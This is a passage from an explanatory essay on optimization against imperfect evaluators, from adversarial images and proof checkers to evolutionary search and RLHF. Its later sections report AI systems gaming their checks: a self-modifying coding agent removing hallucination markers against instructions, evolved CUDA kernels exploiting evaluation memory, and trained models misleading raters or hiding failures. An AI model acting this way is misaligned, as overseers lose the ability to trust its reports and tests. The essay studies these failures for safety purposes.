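In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) ran gradient search against a classifier trained on slightly altered photographs with their original labels (adversarial training). They started from a random image with the same average pixel values and correlations as photographs of the chosen class, then adjusted the pixels to raise the class score. The search produced recognizable objects, whereas this kind of search against ordinary classifiers tends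 to produce noise-like patterns. The robust classifier correctly labeled only 45% of ordinary photographs, fewer than AlexNet. An evaluator's accuracy on ordinary inputs is therefore a poor guide to what a search against it will produce.

The images still contained exploits, though. The Inception Score, a common measure of image quality, is high when a standard classifier labels a set of images confidently and the labels vary. The generated images scored 259, above the 233 of BigGAN, then the leading image generator, and below the 332 of real photographs. On a measure that compares the statistics of generated and real images, where lower is better, they did much worse than BigGAN (36.0 against 7.4). Santurkar and colleagues explain the mismatch by calling their images "essentially adversarial examples", which often fool other classifiers too. If they are right, the search inflated the images'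 score on an evaluator that it had never run against.

Their search also had to stay within a fixed distance of its starting image, so the classifier's robustness may not fully explain the result. Robustness to small changes also did not guarantee that a classifier had learned the right thing. When they trained a classifier to tell horses from zebras and used search to turn images of one animal into the other, one version of the classifier relied on the background instead of the animal.

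### The same changes can fool people

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested whether changes that fool a robust classifier also affect people. They used nine categories of animal, including dogs, frogs and crabs. They started from a photograph and used gradient search to look for a change that would make a classifier stop labelling it as the original animal, or label it as a particular other one. Some of the classifiers had ordinary training and others adversarial.

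In most of the main comparisons, the search could change each image by a straight-line distance of at most 30. Two photographs in the collection are typically about 130 apart, and random changes of up to 30 do not affect what people see. The researchers recruited 119 people online, showed them each image for a fifth of a second, and asked them to pick one of the nine categories. They corrected the results for careless answers.

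Changes designed against the ordinary classifier had almost no effect on people. With changes designed against a robust classifier, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original animal. When the changes targeted a particular animal, people chose it about 60% of the time, versus 11% by guessing. Blending in part of a real picture of the target animal, within the same distance, did not work. Varying the display time from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds made little difference.

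This is evidence that the classifier is robust. Let the true value V be how much an image looks like a dog to people. A search that raised the robust classifier's score for "dog" usually raised V as well, whereas a search against the ordinary classifier raised only the score.

The same images are evidence that people are vulnerable. A fairly small change to a photograph of one animal made most people name another. If V is instead which animal was in front of the camera, those people were fooled, and the search that found the images had no access to their brains. The concentration theorems would apply to people too if photographs met the theorems' assumptions. Gaziv and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds on human sensitivity, because a classifier is an imperfect guide to human vision. Fooling people still took a change about twice as large as fooling a separately trained robust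 network. The experiment does not show how people would judge the images if they could study them for a minute.

*Ironing Out the Squiggles* takes the result as a sign that better training might eventually remove adversarial examples. It connects this to a 2018 disagreement between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky expected that by the time anyone was building human-level AI, learned classifiers would still have flaws that a powerful intelligence could find. Christiano guessed that adversarial training would probably work with a large enough network and enough data. The experiment favors Christiano, but only for searches that stay near a starting image. The measurements by Salvatore and colleagues suggest that an unrestricted search could still find many exploits in even the most resistant networks.

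### Searching where the good candidates are

A developer can also keep the evaluator fixed and change the search. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016) did this with an ordinary classifier similar to AlexNet. It added an image generator, a second neural network that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into a picture. The search followed the gradient back through both networks and adjusted the code instead of the pixels.

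The pictures were much easier to recognize than those from pixel search. The classifier presumably still gives high scores to some kinds of static, but the search can only return pictures the generator makes, and the generator learned to make pictures resembling photographs. So the third premise, that the search can reach the classifier's flaws, fails for most of those flaws.

Restricting the search helps only if the restriction excludes inputs that exploit the evaluator. The search that produced the patterned images that fooled AlexNet was also restricted, but its encoding could still produce countless patterns that don't resemble any recognizable object. Searching over a generator's input codes can have a similar problem if the search moves far from the codes used in training. According to the survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), later work added a learned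 model of realistic codes to guide the search. Quantilizers apply the idea more generally by choosing only among actions from a trusted base distribution.

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, produced natural-looking pictures without a generator. Their evaluator was CLIP, the image-and-caption model whose open version had rated nearly blank images above real photographs. They built each image as a sum of layers, from a single block of color up to a full grid of 224 by 224 pixels, and used gradient search to adjust all the layers at once instead of adjusting pixels directly.

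The layers change which features of the image grow fastest. Suppose brightening any pixel would raise the score slightly. The single block covers all 50,176 pixels, so its gradient is the sum of theirs, and in one step it moves 50,176 times as far as a pixel in the finest layer. Fine static isn't amplified this way, because the gradients of neighboring pixels mostly cancel out in a coarse layer. Broad shapes therefore appear long before static builds up.

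Fort and Whitaker also shifted the image at random and added noise before each scoring, and averaged three CLIP models. These measures without the layers produced images with some structure but no coherent scene. When the layers were included, a search of only 100 steps produced plausible pictures of volcanoes and winter streets. The evidence is mostly example pictures, so it is hard to say how often the method fails.

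Unlike a generator, the layers do not exclude any images, since the finest one can represent almost any picture by itself. Exploits therefore remain possible, and the search did find one kind. CLIP gives a high score to an image that contains the description as written text, so the search tended to spell out the prompt. Favoring natural-looking images does not rule this out, because written words have broad shapes too. Fort and Whitaker prevented it by subtracting points for images that matched the phrase "Optical Character Recognition".

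A developer can combine a robust evaluator with a restricted search. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) used a classifier to steer an image generator that works by gradually removing noise, and got better pictures with a robust classifier than with an ordinary one.

### Proof checkers

Some evaluators are exact or nearly exact. Lean is a language for writing mathematical definitions, theorems and proofs as computer code, and its kernel, a small program, checks every step of a proof. If the score U is whether the kernel accepts a proof, and the true value V is whether the proof establishes the theorem as written in Lean, then U equals V unless the kernel has a bug. Without such a bug, the argument's first premise fails, and more search can only help.

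Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, ran such a search on 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. Language models wrote partial proofs and revised them using Lean's error messages, for up to 3,000 rounds per problem. The search solved nine of the problems, two of which had been open for 56 years, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each.

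The system also used a less exact evaluator. Lean only accepts or rejects a proof, so it cannot show an evolutionary search which failed attempts are more promising. A second group of language models therefore ranked the unfinished proofs by plausibility, clarity and novelty. Tsoukalas and colleagues examined the top-ranked attempts at a sample of problems that the system had failed to solve. Many of these attempts had moved the whole difficulty into one unproved step that restated the problem in slightly different words, and the models kept doing this even when told not to. Others relied on supposedly known results that did not exist. Lean would not accept any of these attempts as a proof, despite their high rankings.

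Larger results have passed the same kind of check. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 mathematical statements written in Lean, many of them open problems. Lean proofs of its statements have confirmed a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra and the existence of a complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere. OpenAI's proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time also used the collection's statement, with only technical adjustments. Because people had written the statements beforehand, whoever produced the proofs could not swap in easier ones.

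### When the formal statement is wrong

Lean does not check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. *Formal Conjectures* calls a statement with the wrong meaning a *misformalization*, and its contributors have fixed 291 of them. For example, an early definition of a polynomial with only odd coefficients also required the zeros above the polynomial's highest power to be odd. No polynomial could satisfy it, so any claim about all such polynomials would have been trivially true. In another example, a question asks for the value of 1/2 × 2 without specifying the type of number. The answer can be 1, but it can also be 0, because Lean rounds down when it divides whole numbers.

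A proof search system built by Tsoukalas and colleagues ran into this gap with problem 57 on a list by the mathematician Ben Green. The problem asks whether two particular spaces of functions are the same, and the system solved a version with real-valued functions. Green then told them that the problem was meant for complex-valued functions. The system couldn't immediately solve that version, but numerical calculations suggested a counterexample, which the system proved correct. In two of the Erdős problems, the system found proofs for one meaning of "density", and after people corrected the statements to specify another, it solved those versions too.

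If V is whether the proof settles the intended question, the proof about real-valued functions was an exploit. The statement given to the search already had a loophole, so the search didn't have to look for one.

Most misformalizations are probably less useful to a search. An audit of 100 statements in *Formal Conjectures* found at least 14 that did not match their sources. Seven of these were still valid problems at least as hard as the originals, four could not be proved at all, and only three were weaker than intended. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) also lists ways in which statements in an older collection of competition problems became too easy, such as omitting part of the problem or adding a helpful assumption.

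People may also want to know whether a written proof is correct, which Lean doesn't check. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a wrong proof of a true statement about a polynomial and asked it to write the proof in Lean. ChatGPT quietly corrected the mistake and returned a valid proof. They found similar mismatches between the written and Lean proofs in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. In one step, the written paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean theorem needs five, so it is weaker. They accept that the Lean code proves the theorem but take no position on whether the written proof is correct.

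Something similar happened by accident in *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026). ChatGPT had drafted a proof with a gap, and the theorem-proving tool Aristotle translated the proof into Lean. The researchers noticed the gap only afterwards. When they translated the Lean proof back into ordinary language, they found that Aristotle had repaired the gap.

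### A bug in the checker

The kernel itself has also had a bug that let it accept false theorems. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Kumar had produced it with AI assistance, and it relied on this bug. The developers issued a fix one hour after receiving a report of the bug, according to their account, which skybrian quoted on a forum in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

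Lean's release notes (2026) attribute the exploit to a malicious program, so an ordinary proof search is less likely to find it by accident. A second, independently written checker did not have this bug. Requiring both checkers to accept a proof would have helped, but Kumar also showed that one proof could exploit this bug together with a different bug in the second checker. Even a proof checker is therefore only nearly exact against a search that can write arbitrary code.

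### Evaluators that keep changing

The argument depends heavily on the evaluator being fixed. In generative adversarial networks, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014), the evaluator is trained too. A generator network makes images, and a discriminator network estimates the probability that an image is a real photograph. Training alternates between the two. The generator learns to raise the discriminator's estimates for its images, and the discriminator learns to distinguish the generator's latest images from photographs.

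Suppose the discriminator sees equal numbers of photographs and generated pictures, and learns to tell them apart as accurately as possible by the animal they show. If an animal appears in a fraction p of the photographs and a fraction q of the generated pictures, the discriminator gives it a score of p/(p + q).

| Animal | Share of photographs | Share of generated pictures | Score | Score after the generator makes only birds and the discriminator retrains |
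|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 50% | 60% | 45% | 100% |
| Dog | 40% | 39% | 51% | 100% |
| Bird | 10% | 1% | 91% | 9% |

If the discriminator stays frozen, the generator gets the highest score by producing only birds. Each bird may look fine, but the pictures as a group no longer resemble the photographs. A real discriminator is a neural network with flaws, so a long search against a frozen copy might well produce images that don't look realistic at all.

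Retraining the discriminator removes the reward for making only birds. Once the generator produces each animal as often as it appears in the photographs, the discriminator scores every image 50%, so no animal is overrated. "Generative Adversarial Nets" proves that the generator converges to the true distribution if both networks are flexible enough and the discriminator reaches its best response at every stage. Real training doesn't meet these conditions. The paper warns that training the generator too long without updating the discriminator could make the generator produce the same few images repeatedly.

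This method needs real photographs as examples of what the discriminator should score highly. Evaluators of business plans or scientific ideas have no comparable supply of examples, so someone has to judge each new kind of exploit. Even with correct labels, retraining can fail, as it did for the fifteen digit-recognition networks that Nguyen and colleagues trained in sequence.

*Formal Conjectures* keeps both fixed and changing versions of its evaluator. When an AI system proves a statement too easily, people inspect the statement and correct it in the main collection if it is wrong. The project also publishes frozen snapshots, which it never corrects, so that systems can be compared fairly. A search against a snapshot can therefore keep using a loophole already fixed in the main collection.

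### Too little feedback to find the flaws

Machine learning researchers have long searched against another kind of fixed evaluator, the *test set*. This is a collection of labelled examples that developers keep out of training and use to measure a finished model. A model's score on the test set only estimates its accuracy on new examples, and thousands of researchers may reuse the same test set for years, keeping the ideas that score well.

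In theory, this can go badly wrong. In *The Ladder* (2015), Blum and Hardt describe how someone could climb a competition's leaderboard without learning anything about the task. Suppose the test set has 10,000 examples, each with one of two equally common labels. The contestant submits many sets of random guesses and notes each set's score. They reverse every set that scored below 50%, then combine all the sets by majority vote. Each set is only slightly better than chance on the test set, but the combined guesses would score about 60% after 1,000 submissions and about 79% after 10,000. On new examples, the method would still be right only half the time.

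The best of 10,000 random submissions would score only about 52%. The difference comes from using the information in every score, much as hill climbing does against an image classifier.

Ordinary research has done much less damage. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test images for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. They concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder. If years of search against the old test sets had caused the drop, the newest models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. Instead, each point gained on the old test came with about 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet, and about 1.7 for CIFAR-10.

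In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs and colleagues looked for the same problem in more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle. Contestants could repeatedly check their scores on one set of examples, but a second set, used only once, decided the final ranking. The two sets of scores mostly agreed, and the researchers found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

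One reason may be that the feedback is limited. A researcher typically gets one number per model and no gradient, and uses it to choose between ideas that there was already some reason to think would work. If people had chosen a million models in advance and tested them all on 50,000 images, there would be at least a 95% chance that every score was within 1.3 percentage points of the model's accuracy on new images of the same kind. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) adds that competing models make many of the same mistakes, so comparing them reveals less about the quirks of the test set than comparing unrelated guesses would. An automated search that submitted thousands of varied candidates and combined their scores would lose much of this protection.

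## Artificial evolution that exploited its simulators and fitness tests

People who write evolutionary search programs have long swapped stories about the results. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Lehman, Clune and colleagues, collects 32 of these stories from the researchers involved. In many of them, the winning candidate did nothing like what the experimenter wanted.

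### Variation, scoring and selection

An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of candidates, such as designs for a walking robot. A list of numbers or instructions, the *genome*, describes each one. The program then repeats three steps:

1. Copy some of the genomes and change the copies at random, sometimes combining parts of two.
2. Run what each genome describes and score it with a *fitness function*, such as the distance a robot walks before it falls.
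3. Use the higher scorers as parents for the next round and drop most of the rest.

The fitness function is the evaluator, and only its scores decide which genomes survive. The program contains no description of the experimenter, what the experimenter wanted, or how the fitness function might go wrong. The random changes to genomes occur regardless of their effects. A genome that scores well because of a bug leaves as many descendants as one that scores equally well by walking, and later changes can improve how it exploits the bug just as they could improve a gait.

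### A simulator that pushed robots out of the ground

Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots, built from small cells, to move across simulated ground. A physics simulator advances in time steps and calculates positions only at the end of each one. Shorter time steps are more accurate but take more computation. To save computation, Cheney's simulator used shorter time steps for robots with many cells and longer ones for robots with few.

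The population evolved toward bodies of only a few cells, which the simulator moved in long time steps. During one step, a robot's lowest cells could pass through the surface of the ground before the simulator checked for contact. The simulator then pushed the cells back up, which gave the robot energy that its own movements had not supplied. By repeating this cycle, the robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground. Cheney's team stopped this by increasing the damping on contact, raising the minimum body size and changing how the simulator chose its time steps.

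Karl Sims encountered a similar problem with simulated swimmers in the 1990s. Small errors in the simulated motion added up when a body part moved fast, and some creatures evolved to twitch small parts rapidly, which drove them through the water at impossible speeds.

### A number too large to store

In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved control programs for stopping aircraft on a carrier deck. In the simulation, a landing aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the program adjusts the pressure on the drums. A program scored well if it put little stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot.

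Feldt expected the problem to take many generations, but nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. The programs had produced forces too large for the computer to store, so the stored value rolled over to zero, as a car's odometer does after its highest reading. The simulator then calculated the stress from a force of zero and gave a perfect score.

This case fits the second premise of the argument about strong search better than the peacock static example does. A working brake has to put some stress on an aircraft, so it probably could not match a score based on zero force.

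### A sorting program that returned nothing

The program GenProg evolves repairs for other programs. The user supplies tests, and a repair's fitness is the number of tests the repaired program passes. MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a program that sometimes sorted numbers incorrectly, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg's solution always returned an empty list, which passed because it has no numbers out of order.

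A correct repair would also have passed, so the search returned the exploit only because it found that first, as happened with the peacock static. Skipping a piece of code probably takes a smaller change than correcting it.

In another program repair experiment, researchers compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores although they were plainly still broken. One candidate had deleted the answer files when it ran, and the test gave full marks to every program when there was no file to compare with. This candidate changed the evaluator, so it falls outside the argument about fixed evaluators, but it shows that a random edit can disable a test.

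### Organisms that stopped replicating when tested

Charles Ofria's experiment came closest to producing something like deception. It used digital organisms, which are short programs that copy themselves. *The genotype-phenotype map of an evolving digital organism* describes how they work in Avida, the most widely used software for running them. Each organism copies its genome one instruction at a time, occasionally with errors, and competes with the others for memory and processor time. It can also read numbers from its environment and calculate with them. In Ofria's experiment, organisms that performed certain calculations ran faster and so replicated faster. The experiment needed no fitness function, because faster replicators become more common without one.

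Ofria wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations, and gains in replication speed would have confused the results. To remove those gains, Ofria made the system pause whenever a mutation occurred, measure the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment, and delete the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

In the first round, replication rates stayed level, then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment gave every organism the same input numbers, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they read those numbers. A plausible sequence starts with a mutation that happened to make copying halt on the test's numbers but continue on others. That mutant did not replicate in the test, so it did not register as faster than its parent. Its descendants also halted in the test, so any that later became faster passed too, and they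 outbred the rest in the main environment.

Ofria then drew the test's numbers from the same random distribution as those in the main environment, so the organisms could no longer tell the two apart by their inputs. This helped, but replication rates still rose, because organisms now used the random inputs to perform the useful calculations only some of the time. A mutant that performed a calculation half of the time had a 50% chance of passing the test by not performing it there. If it passed, it got the benefit half of the time in the main environment. So did its exact copies, which were never tested because they had no new mutation.

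In round three, Ofria tracked replication rates along each line of descent as the organisms lived, and deleted any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors. This worked because the organisms no longer went through a separate test in which they could behave differently.

Two kinds of selection produced the apparent deception. The test removed organisms that copied themselves quickly during the test, while ordinary reproduction favored organisms that copied themselves quickly in the main environment. Organisms that were slow in the test and fast in the main environment therefore did best under both. Lehman and colleagues compare this to playing dead in front of a predator, but the organisms contained only instructions that halted copying after certain inputs. Unlike an agent that knows it is being tested, they had nothing that represented Ofria or the purpose of the test.

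The second kind of selection, competition to reproduce, also makes this different from a plain search for high scores. It favored fast organisms that could pass the test. Under the test alone, an organism that was slow everywhere would have done just as well.

### A circuit that worked on one chip

Scoring candidates on real hardware avoids the errors of a simulator. Adrian Thompson did this with a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose internal connections software can rearrange. His program evolved the connections and scored each arrangement by how well the chip distinguished a high-frequency signal from a lower-frequency one. After 5,000 generations, it had found a circuit that distinguished them perfectly.

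Thompson then disabled the parts of the chip that had no connection to the main circuit. He expected no effect, but the circuit performed worse. The disconnected parts had apparently been influencing it through a subtle electromagnetic effect that a human designer would not have thought to use. The circuit also depended on the laboratory's temperature and on manufacturing quirks of that chip.

Whether this was an exploit depends on what counts as the true value V. The score was accurate for that chip in that room. If V is how well the design would work on any chip of the same model, the score was far too high. Thompson's method removed the gap between simulation and the real world, but not the gap between the test conditions and those of later use.

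### When a language model proposes the changes

In newer systems, a language model makes the changes that used to be random. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve keeps a population of computer programs. A language model reads some of the better ones, along with any advice from the user, and writes modified versions. Fixed code then runs and scores each new program. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes applying AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solutions to most of them and improved on several.

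They also report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited loopholes in the setup. One cause was code that checked a condition only approximately. For example, if a solution has to be a function that is positive everywhere, but the code checks its value at only 1,000 points, a function that dips below zero between those points would pass. Another cause was that some setups used cheap language models, which were unreliable. The team does not report how often this happened. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), which also used AlphaEvolve, warns that the system optimizes whatever the scoring code measures.

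A language model may understand the test it is writing for, so these searches are less clearly blind than Cheney's or Feldt's. It is hard to tell where AlphaEvolve's exploits came from. To find good constructions, Georgiev and colleagues usually had the model write a search program, which then tried up to millions of constructions within its time limit. A function that dips between the checkpoints could have come from the model's plan or from the blind numerical search inside the program.

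#### Sakana AI's graphics-chip code

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolution to write CUDA kernels, small programs that run calculations on Nvidia's graphics chips. The company reported that the kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch, a standard machine learning library. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user then examined some of the kernels and found that the system had avoided the correctness check. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), Sakana AI admitted that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code".

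Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes one common exploit of this type. The submitted kernel does nothing, and the evaluator reads its output from memory that can still hold the correct answer from an earlier calculation. The kernel therefore appears correct and extremely fast.

Sakana AI's researchers returned to the problem that September with a new evolutionary system, which they ran on 200 tasks from KernelBench, the standard test for such code (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*). The average speedup was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times when they left out the tasks with exploitable flaws. Some kernels had fake speedups of 50 to 120 times.

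The flaws included tasks whose correct outputs were so small that rounding errors could exceed them. If every correct value is smaller than the error the test allows, a kernel that returns only zeros will pass. Lange and colleagues built a replacement benchmark that tests each kernel under more varied conditions. On that benchmark, the evolved kernels ran up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch's. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) screened the fastest of the original kernels in Sakana AI's archive for gaming before using them for comparison.

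#### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, evolved a coding agent that rewrites its own code. The agent is a fixed language model plus the software around it, such as its tools for editing files. In each round, an agent from the archive of earlier versions reads the records of its own test results, proposes an improvement and makes it, and the system scores the new version on programming tasks. Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on one benchmark, SWE-bench, rose from 20% to 50%. Much of the improvement was real, since the best agent from that run also solved 28.9% of the tasks on a second benchmark that was not used in the search, compared with 14.2% for the original agent.

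The exploit came from a side experiment. The language model sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call and its result instead of using the tool. In one example from Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, it wrote a fake log of passing tests, which the agent later read and took as genuine. This was probably a language model error rather than something selection had found.

The researchers tried to use evolution to stop the model from inventing tool results. Whenever the agent really used a tool, its software added special markers to the record. The agent lost points if markers appeared in the model's own text, since that meant the model had imitated a tool call. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by legitimate means, such as deleting invented tool results from the text. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications by removing the code that added the markers. The model then had no markers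 to imitate, so the detector found nothing, even though the model could still invent results.

The agent violated an instruction not to change the markers, which a purely random edit could not have done. A comment in the new code describes the change as a switch to a structured format, which doesn't settle whether the model meant to defeat the detector. The detector's code was hidden from the agent during this run. Zhang and colleagues add that such exploits were more frequent when the agent could see that code, which suggests that the model's knowledge of the test made a difference. A successor system, described in *Hyperagents* (2026), can also rewrite its procedure for proposing changes.

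#### Signs of understanding

Other evidence on how far these models understand the tests is mixed. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) evolved programs that decide which parts of a text a language model should keep in memory when space is limited. The evaluator did not check that a program kept the permitted number of parts, and evolution exploited the omission. The search also altered code that was supposed to be off limits. But the standard prompt did not specify which code the language model writing the programs could change, so that model may not have known it was breaking a rule.

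*AgenticEvolve* (2026) reports an audit of 90 runs in which language models designed problem-solving rules. In 120 of 131 failed evaluations, the error message revealed where the evaluator's file was stored, but no run used that information or read the hidden test problems. Two runs deliberately used error messages to get extra information out of the evaluation, though neither extracted any hidden data. One first checked whether its messages would come back, then tried about 150 rules on problems it had made up and returned the rankings as an error. Random mutation would be very unlikely to produce that sequence.

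MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) says that many recent exploits by language models look deliberate. It cites a finding that in 72% of episodes, the model's written reasoning included an explicit rationale for the exploit. This evidence is about language models in general, not evolutionary search specifically, but it is a reason to check the model's reasoning before counting the newest evolutionary cases as blind.

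### How often evolution finds exploits

The older cases show that a blind search can exploit a simulator or a test, but they don't show how often this happens. Lehman and colleagues asked for stories on mailing lists and chose from 90 submissions for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Nobody counted the runs that produced nothing odd. Some of the surprises were legitimate solutions. For example, researchers asked for a gait that would let a six-legged robot walk without its feet touching the ground, which they thought was impossible, and evolution produced one in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

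There is also a bias in the other direction, because most exploits never reach a journal. Researchers usually fix the bug, rerun the experiment and publish only the successful version. For this reason, Lehman and colleagues believe that surprises are common, and they suggest a survey to check.

The stories also show that repairs can take a lot of work. Peter Krcah wanted simulated creatures that jumped, and scored them by the greatest height their center of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that stood still. Krcah then scored the creatures by how high their initially lowest block rose from the ground, and some evolved into long poles that toppled over and swung their feet into the air. In another project, William Punch searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms using a physicists' energy model, and the search put every atom at the same point. After the physicists corrected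 the model, the next results broke a different physical law, and the physicists gave up on the project.

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* analyzed thousands of attempts by agents that repeatedly revise code, using three leading language models. The agents were given one set of tests, and another was held back. In 73.8% of attempts on KernelBench and 46.8% on a set of algorithm problems, the score improved on the visible tests but not on the hidden ones. The share rose with more search, from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. Asking the agents to criticize their own work reduced the rate on KernelBench by 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases, but did not consistently reduce it on the algorithm problems.

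These percentages probably overstate how often exploits, as defined here, occurred. A change that suited only the visible tests, or a gain from a lucky timing measurement, would count as reward hacking even if the agent had found no particular flaw in the evaluator.

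## Whether optimizing for human approval produces manipulation without intent

Chatbot developers often use people's approval as the score. Raters compare answers, or users press a thumbs-up button, and developers train the model to give more of the kinds of answers they like. The score U is how good an answer looks to the person judging it, and the true value V is how good it is. These can differ because people usually see only part of what happened. Someone who asks an AI agent to install software may see a short log but not the state of the computer, and a rater with three minutes can't check a long document. Training reinforces whatever raises the ratings, including anything that raises them by causing people to misjudge the answer.

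### An agent that hides its failures

Suppose users approve of an installation unless they see an error message. One policy succeeds 70% of the time and reports every failure. Another succeeds 60% of the time and hides 90% of its failures. In 100 installations, the second policy fails 40 times and hides 36 of those failures, so users approve of 96 installations. Its approval rate is 26 points higher than the first policy's, although its success rate is 10 points lower.

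Being more skeptical of all clean logs does not fix this. Suppose users rate a reported failure 0 and a clean log r on average. The first policy then averages 0.7r and the second 0.96r, so the second wins for any r above zero. To correct for this, users would have to know which policy produced each log. A clean log from the first policy always means success, but one from the second means success only 62.5% of the time (60 in 96). If users rated clean logs by these success rates, the policies would average 0.70 and 0.96 × 0.625 = 0.60, which are their true success rates.

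Optimizing for human approval can produce manipulation even if the model doesn't want to hide anything. A model that varies its behavior at random will sometimes suppress an error message. Raters score those attempts higher than the ones that show the error, so training makes suppression more common.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a formal version. In their model, a rater sees part of each run, forms a belief about what happened, and tends to prefer the run with the higher believed value. Standard training then maximizes believed value, which is U, instead of V. A run's *overestimation error* is U − V if that is positive and zero otherwise. Its *underestimation error* is V − U if that is positive and zero otherwise. Lang and colleagues use the averages of these errors to define two failures relative to a reference policy:

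- *Deceptive inflation*: the policy has a higher average overestimation error and a higher U.
- *Overjustification*: the policy has a lower average underestimation error and a lower V. An example is an agent that fills the log with details the user would rather not read, to prove that it did the work.

They prove that a policy that is best by U but not by V must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with one that is best by V but not by U. The proof assumes that what the rater sees depends only on what happened and not on chance. For any policy, U − V equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error. Switching from the policy that is best by V to the one that is best by U raises U and lowers V, so this difference must grow. Either overestimation has risen, which is deceptive inflation because U has risen too, or underestimation has fallen,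 which is overjustification because V has fallen too. In the installation example, the average overestimation error rises from 0 to 0.36.

The theorem describes what happens if the top-rated policy is not the best one, but it does not establish how often this happens. Lang and colleagues also show that U equals V if the rater knows the exact policy and reasons perfectly, an assumption they call unrealistic. A more practical fix is to build the rater's limited view into the training method. They tested this in four small cases where ordinary training had chosen the wrong action. The modified method chose the best action in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. The fix requires knowing what raters believe when they see a given log. Even then, if two outcomes look identical to the raters, their ratings can't show how much they value each one.

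### Raters who approved more wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the mechanism on real people. They trained one small language model to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice, and another to write programs. The training scores imitated human judgment. For the questions, they used two reward models trained on people's judgments. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests.

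They then paid 35 people to judge answers and 10 students to judge programs. The people judging answers had three minutes and the full passage for each one. The students had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more money for correct judgments. Approval rose after training in every case, but correctness barely improved.

| Task and training score | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
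|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained question-answering model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The trained programming model wrote incorrect programs that were harder to read and could pass all of a rater's three to five tests, even though the model had never seen them. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

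The question-answering half of this evidence has a serious problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models were not given the passages. In the one setting they reran, they used a newer language model, let it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original study. When they brought back the missing-text problem but kept their other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy did not fall as its score rose. They did not repeat the study with human raters.

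The original researchers replied in the forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argue that cutting long texts is common when computing power is limited, and that real raters can't check long documents either. They still call the result unintended, but concede that "intentionality is a spectrum".

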